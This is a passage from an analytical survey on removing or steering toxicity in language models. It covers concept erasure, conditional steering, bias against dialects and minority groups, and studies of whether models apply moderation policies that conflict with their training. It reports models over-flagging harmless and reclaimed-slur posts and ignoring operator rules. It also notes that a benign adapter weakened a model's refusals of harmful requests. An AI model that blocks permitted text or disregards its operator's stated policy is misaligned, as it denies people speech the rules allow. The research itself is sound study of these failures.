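Another experiment comes closer to showing whose values a model learns. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the amount of data cannot explain it. The researchers would have to ask women and men to rate the trained models' answers to find out whether those answers match either group's view of toxicity.

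## Can removing one concept serve several definitions?

A chatbot trained on women's ratings differed slightly from one trained on men's ratings. Preference training can produce this difference because it uses information about which of two answers a rater preferred. Concept erasure and related model edits start from similar labels but discard most of this information.

### Reversing the labels

ProFS takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, subtracts one activation from the other, and removes the directions along which the differences are largest. Suppose one pair consists of the replies "That's a stupid idea" and "How brave of you to share that". A forum that values courtesy marks the first reply as toxic, while one that values plain speaking marks the second, because its members read the politeness as a sneer. The two forums' difference vectors for this pair differ only in sign.

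If the forums disagree like this about every pair, the matrix of differences T becomes −T. The directions that ProFS removes depend only on TᵀT, and

(−T)ᵀ(−T) = TᵀT.

Both forums therefore get the same edited model, even if they disagree about only some of the pairs. Swapping the labels in a pair flips the sign of its difference vector, but the sign cancels because each pair contributes that vector multiplied by itself. Choosing the toxic text in each pair at random would also produce the same edit.

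This is a deduction from the formulas, not an experimental result. Uppaal and colleagues value the underlying property because it protects the edit from labelling errors, but it also prevents the edit from reflecting labels that annotators reversed because they hold a different view of what is toxic.

The centring step is a small exception. ProFS first protects the direction μ, the average of the texts labelled non-toxic, and swapping all the labels changes which texts those are. If the non-toxic average were (10, 0) and the toxic average were (10, 1), ProFS would remove the direction perpendicular to (10, 0) before the swap and the direction perpendicular to (10, 1) after it. These two directions are about 6 degrees apart. The angle would be larger if the two averages pointed in very different directions, but in GPT-2 μ mostly represents commas and common words, which both kinds of text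 contain.

A community's definition can still affect ProFS through the choice of pairs. If the community's members find neither text in a pair toxic, a developer would leave that pair out, which would change T.

LEACE, which makes the average toxic and non-toxic activations equal, gives exactly the same result for a label and its opposite. Swapping the labels turns the covariance vector c into −c. Its formula contains c twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so the signs cancel. The *LEACE* paper also gives a version for cases where the label of every text is known:

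x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − average z),

where Σ_XZ is the covariance of the activations with the label and Σ_ZZ⁺ is, for a single label, one divided by its variance. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of both Σ_XZ and the last bracket, so even this version moves every text to the same place.

Reversing only some labels can change the direction of c, and therefore what LEACE removes. But if a quarter of the raters reverse every label and each rater sees a random sample of texts, c on average becomes half as long and keeps its direction, so LEACE removes the same direction as before. If half the raters reverse every label, c shrinks to zero on average and there is nothing to remove.

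Some methods do distinguish the two sides. Ordinary activation steering adds the vector from the toxic average to the non-toxic average, so swapping the labels reverses the vector. However, some methods called steering don't make this distinction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that one of them, which removes an activation's component along a concept, is a special case of LEACE for standardised activations. It also describes "switching", which reverses the concept's covariance with the activations instead of setting it to zero. Switching preserves the distinction between toxic and non-toxic texts, but it exchanges the two, so swapping the labels doesn't change the result.

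Erasure therefore removes a distinction regardless of which side a community accepts. ProFS still makes GPT-2 less abusive because the test prompts make abusive output more likely, and the edit removes part of that effect. If a writer who wanted abusive dialogue for a prison drama reversed every label, the edit would produce the same, milder model.

### Two communities with different directions

Complete reversals are probably rare. Two communities are more likely to agree about threats and differ about swearing or jokes about religion, so their toxicity directions would partly overlap. For example, community A's labels might give the direction a = (1, 0) and community B's labels the direction b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1.

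Removing a sets the first number to zero. This turns b into (0, 0.8), so 80% of its length remains. Removing the average of the two directions, which is (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1, leaves 45% of the length of each. Removing both directions leaves nothing of either, but it also removes anything else the model stores in the plane containing them.

If the angle between two directions is θ, removing one direction leaves sin θ of the other, and removing their average leaves sin(θ/2) of each.

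| Angle between a and b | Left of b after removing a | Left of each after removing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 34% | 17% |
| 53° (the example) | 80% | 45% |
| 90° | 100% | 71% |
| 180° (reversed labels) | 0% | the average is zero |

These percentages measure length, not the probability of a toxic answer, and later layers might amplify what the edit leaves behind. They still show that one edit can serve two definitions quite well if their directions are close together, but badly otherwise.

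The edit also affects speech that a community accepts. A teasing style of greeting might lie along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to b and so not toxic by B's definition. Removing a leaves 60% of the greeting, removing the average leaves 89%, and removing both leaves nothing. Removing both directions enforces both communities' prohibitions but also removes things that one of them permits. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so losing two may matter little, but that depends on what they contain.

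A developer might instead pool the two communities' pairs and use ProFS to find one direction. If each community supplies half the pairs and the differences are equally large, ProFS finds the average direction. With 90 pairs from A and 10 from B, it finds a direction only 3 degrees from a. Removing that direction leaves about 5% of a and 77% of b. Pooling favours the larger group, much as a majority vote does.

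In principle, a developer can erase one community's distinction and keep the other's. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that erases one label and preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label. In the example, the transformation that sends (x, y) to (0.75y, y) sends a to (0, 0) and leaves b unchanged. A developer could erase toxicity in the same way while preserving a label for dialect.

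This protection distorts other vectors. The vector (0, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), which is a quarter longer. If a and b were only 20 degrees apart, the same vector would become almost three times as long. If a and b pointed in the same or exactly opposite directions, no linear transformation could erase one and preserve the other. The method also protects only what somebody has labelled.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes another constraint, that erasure work separately within each group of texts. If the groups were texts from two communities, and each community had its own toxic direction, a single linear edit would have to remove both directions, with the drawback described above.

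Experiments on other concepts suggest that such side effects occur. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) examines earlier methods for erasing objects and styles, and finds that other concepts deteriorated noticeably even though the methods include a term meant to protect them. The paper attributes this to a least-squares fit, which minimises the total error but can damage individual concepts, particularly those correlated with the target or not at right angles to it.

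### What the removed directions represent

The drawbacks of an edit depend on which features lie in the subspace it removes. The two directions that ProFS removed from GPT-2 mostly promote swearwords, and communities disagree about whether swearwords are toxic. Uppaal and colleagues found similar directions in different samples of the data.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for a richer representation of toxicity. A concept cone consists of all the vectors that one can make by adding up a few basic directions in positive amounts:

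λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …, with every λ at least zero.

Every vector in the cone should affect the model's behaviour in the same way. A cone normally contains v but not −v, so unlike the subspace used in erasure, it can distinguish a direction from its opposite.

The method worked well for simple factual statements. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing vectors from a five-dimensional truth cone switched the model's answers from true to false in all the tests. For toxicity, the researchers used ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. They could not train a cone because they first needed one direction that worked, and neither of the two they tried did. Removing the difference between the average toxic and non-toxic activations stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still did not write toxic text. Removing a direction found by comparing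 a model that produces toxic text with one that doesn't made the output unintelligible.

This is weak evidence that toxicity has no simple direction. The researchers were trying to make a safety-trained model produce toxic text, which is harder than making a model produce less of it. They describe the attempt in one paragraph of an appendix. They also failed to find a cone for sentiment, although earlier research had found a linear direction for it. GloSS did find subspaces whose removal reduced toxicity in several newer models. One explanation for the difference is that GloSS selects its directions with a list of bad words, while many toxic statements about minorities contain none. But the models, data and aims all differed, so the two results do not test that explanation.

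In their June 2026 review, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) also list as an obstacle that toxic directions mix toxicity with sentiment, intensity and identity. If so, removing such a direction also weakens the model's representation of strong feeling and of some groups of people.

### Costs for minority groups and dialects

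In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested detoxified models on texts in different dialects and texts that mentioned different groups. Detoxification had made the models less useful for African-American English and for mentions of minority identities, according to both automatic measures and human judges. The researchers traced the problem to accidental correlations in the toxicity data. For example, if many comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, a method can learn to avoid the word as well as the abuse.

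Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, then trained other versions after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The researchers compared the models' loss on various texts. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to the actual next token (a word or part of a word), so a higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

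Filtering raised the loss on every group of texts compared, but not equally. The original model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. It also raised the loss more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted that text best.

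The original model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in the variety closest to white speakers' English, and filtering widened the gap. Even before filtering, the model gave tokens in the first set about half as much probability, on average, as tokens in the second.

Filtering disadvantaged speakers of African-American English because the model predicted their dialect less well, but human ratings do not show that it was ruder to them. Perspective's scores did suggest that it was. By those scores, the strictest filter reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 from 72% to 22% for African-American English and from 59% to 14% for the other variety. Human raters, who scored continuations from 0 to 1, saw average toxicity fall from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the other variety. The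 differences between the dialects in these ratings are within the margin of error.

A researcher who looks only at loss could also easily miss a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. If a filter blocks 99% of texts about actresses, for example, the loss per token for a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046.

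One argument for accepting some of these drawbacks comes from Welbl and colleagues, who say that language models have no identity, so it isn't safe for them to generate reclaimed slurs, even if members of a group can use them safely. They acknowledge that this position would be wrong for some applications. The argument is fairly strong for a chatbot speaking in its own voice. It is weaker for a model that translates a user's messages, summarises a discussion or writes dialogue for a character, because these tasks require it to handle language that it would not use itself.

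Neither study measures the damage done by concept erasure. Filtering removes whole documents from the training data, while an edit changes a few directions in a trained model, so an edit could do much less damage. The cause Xu and colleagues identified would still apply, because a direction computed from labels that correlate with dialect will partly represent dialect. How much the edit degrades the model's handling of the dialect depends on how much the directions representing the dialect overlap with the removed subspace.

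Later research has mostly extended the concern to other languages. In their survey, Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that detoxification can carry over from one language to another but sometimes makes a model's writing worse in languages other than English. They also cite Stranisci and Hardmeier, who argued in 2025 that filtering harmful content can deepen the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups. But their warning that detoxification can suppress identity-related language relies on three papers from 2021, including the two described here. The warning is plausible for current models, but figures from a model with 1.4 billion parameters are weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

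### Grading an edit by its own definition

Tests of an edit can miss these side effects if the grader uses the same definition of toxicity as the edit. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers trained models on data labelled with Perspective scores, then graded those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. DExperts, which reduced toxicity more than ProFS in the comparison above, was one of the methods that relied on Perspective's labels. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that avoids the dialect gets a better score.

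Switching to Detoxify, the classifier used to evaluate ProFS and GloSS, does not remove the circularity, because it was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Detoxify's documentation warns that it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". An edit that removes swearing will therefore score well on Detoxify whether or not the swearing was hostile.

Suppose a model writes 40 replies that community A or community B considers toxic. Both object to 20 of them, only A objects to 10 that contain friendly swearing, and only B objects to 10 that are polite but demeaning. An edit based on A's labels removes the friendly swearing and half of the replies that both reject. The number of toxic replies falls by two thirds under A's definition, from 30 to 10, but by only one third under B's, from 30 to 20. The model also loses 10 replies that B considers harmless. An evaluation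 that uses A's classifier would report only the two-thirds reduction.

Welbl and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by filtering the model's answers with one classifier and grading them with another, Jigsaw's Perspective. The two were not fully separate, because the first was trained on news comments whose ratings Jigsaw's researchers helped collect. Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the answers. After strong detoxification, the human raters judged most of the answers that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. Among the most strictly filtered model's answers, 30.2% of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

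As a method removes the answers that a classifier correctly flags as toxic, false positives make up a growing share of the answers still flagged. Further efforts to lower the score then mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say they can't tell whether lowering such scores further would reduce toxicity as people judge it or only add to the side effects.

The grader can also change. Pozzobon and colleagues' rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, described earlier, cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models. A researcher who compared a new method's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

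An independent classifier would expose some of these errors, but it would still apply only one definition. To find out whether an edit serves both A and B, researchers would need both communities to rate the model's answers.

### Steering only when a text looks toxic

Some newer methods intervene only when the model appears to be producing toxic text, which should do less damage to other text. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, combine several such conditions. Their method changes the activation h at each step of writing:

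h ← h + α · g · (m ⊙ v).

Here v is the vector from the average toxic activation to the average non-toxic one, and α sets the strength. The number g is between 0 and 1 and depends on how toxic the whole activation looks. The list m has a 0 or a 1 for each number in the activation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the method changes only the numbers marked 1.

The method marks a number in the activation 1 only if it passes two tests. The number's values must differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples, which the researchers check once in advance. Its current value must also be more likely for a toxic text than for a non-toxic one, which the method checks at every step by treating both sets of values as bell curves. Suppose a number averages 2 in toxic texts and 0 in non-toxic texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The method changes a current value of 1.5, which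 has a 73% probability of coming from a toxic text, but not a value of 0.5, which has a 27% probability.

The researchers allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and performance on a knowledge benchmark to fall by at most 3%. Within those limits, the share of toxic continuations from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with an existing conditional method and to 0.48% when they added the two tests. For the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, it fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with the existing method and to 2.32% with the added tests. This is good evidence that a method can reduce toxicity, as one classifier measures it, without making a model much worse at other tasks.

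Unlike erasure, this method depends on which side is called toxic. If a developer swaps the labels, v reverses, and the second test selects the opposite values. But the method intervenes when a text looks toxic, whether or not a particular community objects to it. Fereidouni and colleagues built their examples from prompts that Perspective scored above 0.5 or below 0.2. A reclaimed slur in a friendly greeting could easily trigger the same intervention as an insult.

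The calculation above assumes that toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common. The researchers suggest that an operator who expects mostly harmless text could assume a lower share of toxic text. If the operator assumes 10%, the probability of toxicity at a value of 1.5 falls from 73% to 23%, and the method no longer changes that value. Lowering the assumed share makes the method more lenient, but, like adjusting a threshold on Perspective's score, it can't replace one definition of toxicity with another.

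However, an operator could keep a separate vector and separate tests for each community. This would take little storage. For Gemma, the vector and the statistics for both tests come to about 20,000 numbers, so a hundred communities would need about two million, compared with the model's four billion weights. The number g may also need a small classifier. Collecting the examples would be harder. Fereidouni and colleagues used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, although 700 of each were enough to steer a model away from simpler concepts such as football. The operator would also have to decide which community's version applies to each conversation.

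### Separate edits for separate groups

Language is one way to choose between versions, because a model can usually recognise it from the text. *Soteria* (2025) presents edits to the parts of a model most important for a particular language. These edits reduced unsafe answers in languages with a lot of training data, such as English and Chinese, and in languages with little.

These results come partly from XSafety, a set of tests translated from existing single-language collections and verified by annotators. Translated tests are useful for checking whether a model is as safe in one language as in another, but they can't show whether an edit respects different definitions. Every translation keeps the original judgment of what is unsafe, so a method that imposed one country's standard everywhere could get a perfect score.

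Language is also a poor proxy for community. The Scot and the outsider who disagree about the joke at the beginning both speak English, and Arabic speakers live under many different laws. One person may belong to several communities and use the same language in all of them.

A developer could instead store an edit for each community as a separate patch. ProFS replaces the weights W with W − PW, so the developer can keep W and subtract PW only when needed. In the earlier example, A's patch would remove a and leave 80% of b, while B's patch would remove b and leave 80% of a. This is better for each community than removing the average, which leaves 45% of the direction that community wants to remove. Separate patches don't help communities with reversed labels, because their patches would be identical.

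Separate adapters can serve communities with opposite preferences. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. The developer can use DPO to train one adapter per community, so that opposite preferences lead to opposite training. Adapters take little storage, but each needs its own preference data and can have unintended effects.

Dan and colleagues describe two studies that give reason to worry about such effects. Upadhayay and Behzadan found that training an adapter to teach a model a new language made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the training data was harmless. Poppi and colleagues found that training on a small amount of toxic text in one language could make a model unsafe in other languages, apparently because the languages share some of the relevant weights. An adapter that allows one community's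 banter might therefore also weaken the model's resistance to threats, so its developer would have to retest the model on the texts that every community rejects.

### Keeping toxicity readable

Conditional methods need to detect toxicity in a model's activations before acting on it. Erasure is meant to prevent linear classifiers from doing this. After LEACE, each number in the activation has the same average for toxic and non-toxic texts, so the second test in GAPS could use only differences in how widely the values spread. A developer who erases toxicity from a layer can mostly no longer use it for conditional steering there. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label, but an operator can't rely on this.

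Even filtering the training data makes it harder for a model to recognise toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of their original model, and it reached an F1 of 0.78. It reached 0.73 on the activations of the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The drop is modest, but moderators need models that can recognise toxicity, and a model that is worse at this could also be worse at checking its own answers.

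The alternative is to leave the representation of toxicity in place and change only what the model writes. Preference training already does something like this. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the toxic vectors remained after DPO and were easy to reactivate. This is a weakness if the aim is to stop anyone from ever producing death threats with a published model, but it is useful for disputed language because an operator can change the rule without rebuilding the model.

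A developer might erase the part of toxicity that the definitions share and use steering for the parts where they differ. The developer would first have to show that the shared part has its own direction in the model's activations, separate from swearing in general.

The experiments on GAPS do not test conflicting definitions, since the examples came from one set of Perspective scores and one classifier graded all the answers. *Soteria*'s results on XSafety don't either, because of the translated judgments. A suitable test could borrow from CoPE's training, in which the same text appears with opposite labels under different policies. Researchers would collect requests on which communities A and B want different answers, along with requests for things that both reject. They would set the model up for each community in turn and have members of that community rate the answers. A permanently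 edited model with no setting for the community would treat both alike, so it would fail at least one of them whenever they want incompatible answers. A switchable edit would have to do better on those requests without producing more of what both communities reject.

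## Do models apply a definition that conflicts with their training?

An operator can give one model a different written rule for each community instead of maintaining a separate edit for each. This works only if the model follows a rule even when it would have decided differently without one.

High accuracy is poor evidence that a model can apply a definition that conflicts with its training. Suppose a forum's rule matches the labels a model would give by default on 950 of 1,000 comments. The model would be 95% accurate even if it ignored the rule, and applying the rule correctly to the other 50 comments would add only five percentage points.

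Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, show that giving models the wrong definition can have little effect on their average accuracy. They had nine language models, most of them from 2024, label texts from five toxicity datasets. Average accuracy was 80.3% when the models received only the name of the concept, 82.0% with the dataset's own definition, and 80.0% with definitions borrowed from elsewhere. The borrowed definitions did change the models' decisions. Narrow ones, which require an attack on a group, reduced the share of texts flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the broadest, which covers any disruptive behaviour in a game, raised it by 13 points. Some of the changed decisions corrected earlier errors and others introduced new ones, so accuracy hardly changed. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so an operator could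 not have used it to detect that they had pasted in the wrong policy.

### Counting only the conflicts

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, propose a measure meant to leave out the texts on which rule and habit agree. They first ask a model to answer REMOVE or ALLOW without giving it any criteria. They then put a rule in the system prompt and collect the texts whose first decision conflicts with it in a set D. The override success rate is

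OSR = (texts in D on which the model changes its decision) / (all texts in D).

They call the remainder, 1 − OSR, alignment inertia. If a model removes 80 jokes about nationalities and then allows 60 of them under a rule that permits such jokes, its OSR is 75% and its alignment inertia is 25%.

The hate speech test used 500 posts. The dataset's raters had labelled 150 of them hate speech, 200 offensive and 150 neither. The permissive rule removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people for a protected characteristic. The restrictive rule removes slurs, derogatory language and anything that could be considered offensive, and includes an instruction to remove a post when in doubt. With the permissive rule, Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision in 50.9% of the cases in D and Mistral 7B in 73.4%. With the restrictive rule, the figures were 48.0% and 58.1%. On this evidence, a model would follow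 a platform's policy written into the prompt in only about half to three quarters of conflicts.

That is probably too pessimistic, because D also contains many texts that involve no conflict. For the permissive rule, D contains every post the model first removed, including hate speech that the rule still prohibits. For the restrictive rule, it contains every post the model first allowed, including harmless ones. Barreto and colleagues list which labels each rule should remove and report the percentage of decisions each model changed for each label. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

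| Rule and model | Published OSR | Changed, where the labels required a change | Changed, where the labels required none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, Llama | 50.9% | 156 of 227 (69%) | 34 of 146 (23%) |
| Permissive, Mistral | 73.4% | 222 of 265 (84%) | 82 of 149 (55%) |
| Restrictive, Llama | 48.0% | 24 of 28 (86%) | 37 of 99 (37%) |
| Restrictive, Mistral | 58.1% | 13 of 14 (93%) | 37 of 72 (51%) |

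Mistral scored high under the permissive rule partly because it allowed 82 hate speech posts that, according to the labels, it should have kept removing. Under the restrictive rule, both models seem to apply the definition too broadly rather than fail to apply it. They removed nearly all the offensive posts they had earlier allowed, but also a third to a half of the harmless ones. The offensive posts were very few, only 28 for one model and 14 for the other. The clearest remaining sign in the table of a model keeping to its earlier behavior is that Llama still removed 71 of the 227 posts that the permissive rule allows.

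Even the corrected figures rely on labels that raters made for another purpose. A post that insults people as members of a group could count as hate speech in this dataset without explicitly dehumanising anyone. The permissive rule allows such a post, so Mistral may have been right about some of the 82. The study covers both hate speech and medical misinformation, but the prompt it prints for both asks the model to review a "health claim". If the models received that wording with abusive posts, their first-round answers may not reliably show how they usually judge such posts.

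Barreto and colleagues also trained an adapter for each model and rule, using 1,500 examples labelled according to the rule. This raised the OSR in one of the four hate speech conditions and lowered it in the other three.

| Rule and model | OSR with the prompt | OSR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive, Llama | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Permissive, Mistral | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Restrictive, Llama | 48.0% | 21.3% |
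| Restrictive, Mistral | 58.1% | 11.6% |

They find it paradoxical that training Llama to be stricter made it less able to override its permissive decisions. The figures for each label suggest a simpler explanation. Of the 99 harmless posts in D, Llama removed 37 with the prompt and only 5 after training, as its training labels required. It made 22 of the 28 changes that the labels required, compared with 24 before training. Most of the fall in its OSR is therefore an improvement. For Mistral, only the total is available. It changed 10 decisions, so it missed at least 4 of the 14 changes that the labels required, and the training may have done harm.

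The researchers chose openly published models so that no hidden instruction from a provider could explain the resistance. The drawback is that both models are small and old. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, so results from them are weak evidence about the models that a large platform would use in 2026.

### Newer models

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest of 2025. The benchmark applies four sets of rules to 2,000 texts, and each set permits whatever it does not list. The rules for an esports chat prohibit insults based on gender but permit insults in general, while the rules for shopping reviews prohibit all insults. "You play like an idiot" should therefore be allowed in the chat but not in a review. Dong and colleagues report that models often did not change their judgments when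 the rules changed, especially when a rule departed from general safety norms.

The labelling method makes the size of the problem hard to judge. Three language models labelled each text, and people intervened only when all three disagreed. If the three models share the tendency being tested, the labels will reflect it, and a tested model that has the same tendency will appear correct. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, was also among the models tested.

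Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoid this problem by changing a single word. They filled each of 421 HateCheck sentence templates with seven different groups, so that the correct label stayed the same. In September 2026 they ran the sentences through four current models from Chinese companies. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95% on HateCheck as a whole. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations of these misses often described the sentence as dislike of one individual, although the models had classified the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group.

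Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women only fell to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition also lists national or ethnic origin, but not immigration status. With it in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list, and its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. HateCheck labels those sentences hateful, so they counted as errors even though Hy4 had followed the definition's wording.

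Some of the gap for women may come from ordinary English. "That woman" is a normal way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a group, so a threat against "that woman" is not clearly an attack on women. But this cannot explain why Hy4, before it received the definition, passed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. That difference more likely comes from a fixed habit in the model.

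### Adding and removing a definition

If a definition controls what a model does, removing it should make the results worse. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this on four hate speech datasets by running the same texts with and without the dataset's definition. Most of the models they tested are decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return one answer with a score instead of writing a reply. They also included CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies.

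Across 28 comparisons, covering seven models on four datasets, adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8, significantly reduced it in 8, and made no clear difference in 12. CoPE agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition. The models did respond to the definitions, which changed up to 28% of a decision model's answers. On one dataset, a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters changed its answers on 21% of the texts, from wrong to right on 7% and from right to wrong on 14%.

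Paschalides and colleagues also divided each definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers with a fixed rule. On three of the datasets, this significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11, even though each question is simpler than the full definition. A text has to pass every question to count as hateful, so one wrong answer can cause a hateful text to be missed. On HateCheck, the share of hateful sentences that one model found fell from 76% to 17%.

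The study tested two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, only with the definition. Their scores were mostly high, with F1 averaged over hateful and harmless texts reaching 0.976 on HateCheck. Without a comparison run that omitted the definition, we can't tell how much it contributed to these scores.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, come closer to an answer for large current models, because they varied how much of a policy each model received. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to build their benchmark. The shortest prompt gave 242 words of label descriptions. The longest added the reasons for the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, bringing the total to about 3,000 words. Bluesky does not publish its rules for human moderators, so the researchers used those of Hive, a company whose software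 labels some of Bluesky's posts.

Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 followed the same pattern as the openly published models. Even so, 95% to 96% of predictions stayed the same from one version of the policy to another. This is possible because most posts are harmless, and a model that goes from flagging 8% of posts to 4% can leave 96% of its decisions unchanged. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, but the comparison is rough because only 27 of those posts were unsafe.

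This is good evidence that current models become more lenient when a policy spells out its exceptions. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) likewise found that two compact models moderated better with a long policy, compiled by another model from web searches, than with a definition alone. However, Majumdar and colleagues used a policy that a mainstream platform might well adopt. They did not ask GPT-5.6 to permit content it normally flags or remove content it normally allows.

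Examples also affect how a model applies written rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, asked a decision model called Jev to name the rule a text broke, or to answer that it broke none. On sentences sorted under 41 Facebook hate speech policies, Jev was right 29.4% of the time with the policies alone and 51.6% when it also saw five similar sentences with their past decisions. Adding past cases raised its accuracy by 12 and 5 percentage points on two sets of Reddit comments.

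Adding the written rules to the cases had much less effect. With the possible answers held fixed, it changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.0 points for both Jev and a second model, Laya. In the Facebook test, Jev did slightly better when meaningless codes replaced the policies' names in the past cases (52.5% right, compared with 50.9%). Jev could hardly have been interpreting a policy identified only by a code, so it was presumably following the decisions on similar sentences. A platform may accept this, as Xiaohongshu does with its library of precedents, provided that someone relabels the cases whenever the policy changes.

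### An audit with reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs test a model's habits severely, because the word itself usually signals abuse. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited four moderation systems that a platform might use in place of Perspective. The systems differ in where they keep their policy:

| System | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | A fixed list of 14 hazards, one of them speech that demeans people for personal characteristics | Safe or unsafe, with the hazard |
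| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Categories used in its training data, with no definition for hate speech | Yes or no to three questions, such as whether a request is harmful |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Published definitions of its categories | A score for each category |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | A written policy in the prompt, which a user can amend | The probability of a violation |

The test set was the 300 posts that Black, queer and female participants had labelled in the earlier study of reclaimed slurs. By majority vote, the participants labelled about 59% of the posts as using the slur in a reclaimed sense. Chance and Chang also tested Perspective and four general models, including GPT-4o.

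None of the systems agreed well with the participants. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and was right only 37% of the time, although its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses as hate, which conflicts with its own definition, because a group member who uses the word with pride isn't demeaning anyone.

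The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four models and lowered it for two. The prompt did not identify the speaker or their purpose, so the audit does not show whether that information would help. The researchers could not add a definition to Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. Majumdar and colleagues gave a Llama Guard model Bluesky's full policy, but it was still much worse at detecting unsafe posts than the general model it was built from.

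ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the probability it assigned to a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts might mean that the model applied the exception a little, or only that the probabilities for derogatory posts started closer to 1 and were harder to shift. Omni-Moderation's gain is harder to interpret, because the audit describes its output as scores in one place and as written answers in another.

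The models that wrote explanations used the vocabulary of the new definitions whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in their reasons for calling a post derogatory. To a moderator reading those reasons, the model would appear to be applying the definition, even where the definition had not changed the label.

Participants also answered a slightly different question than the models did. They judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not include this assumption. A model that called a post derogatory may have assumed that the author was an outsider, which is reasonable when the prompt doesn't specify.

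### Habit, vague rule or mismatched label

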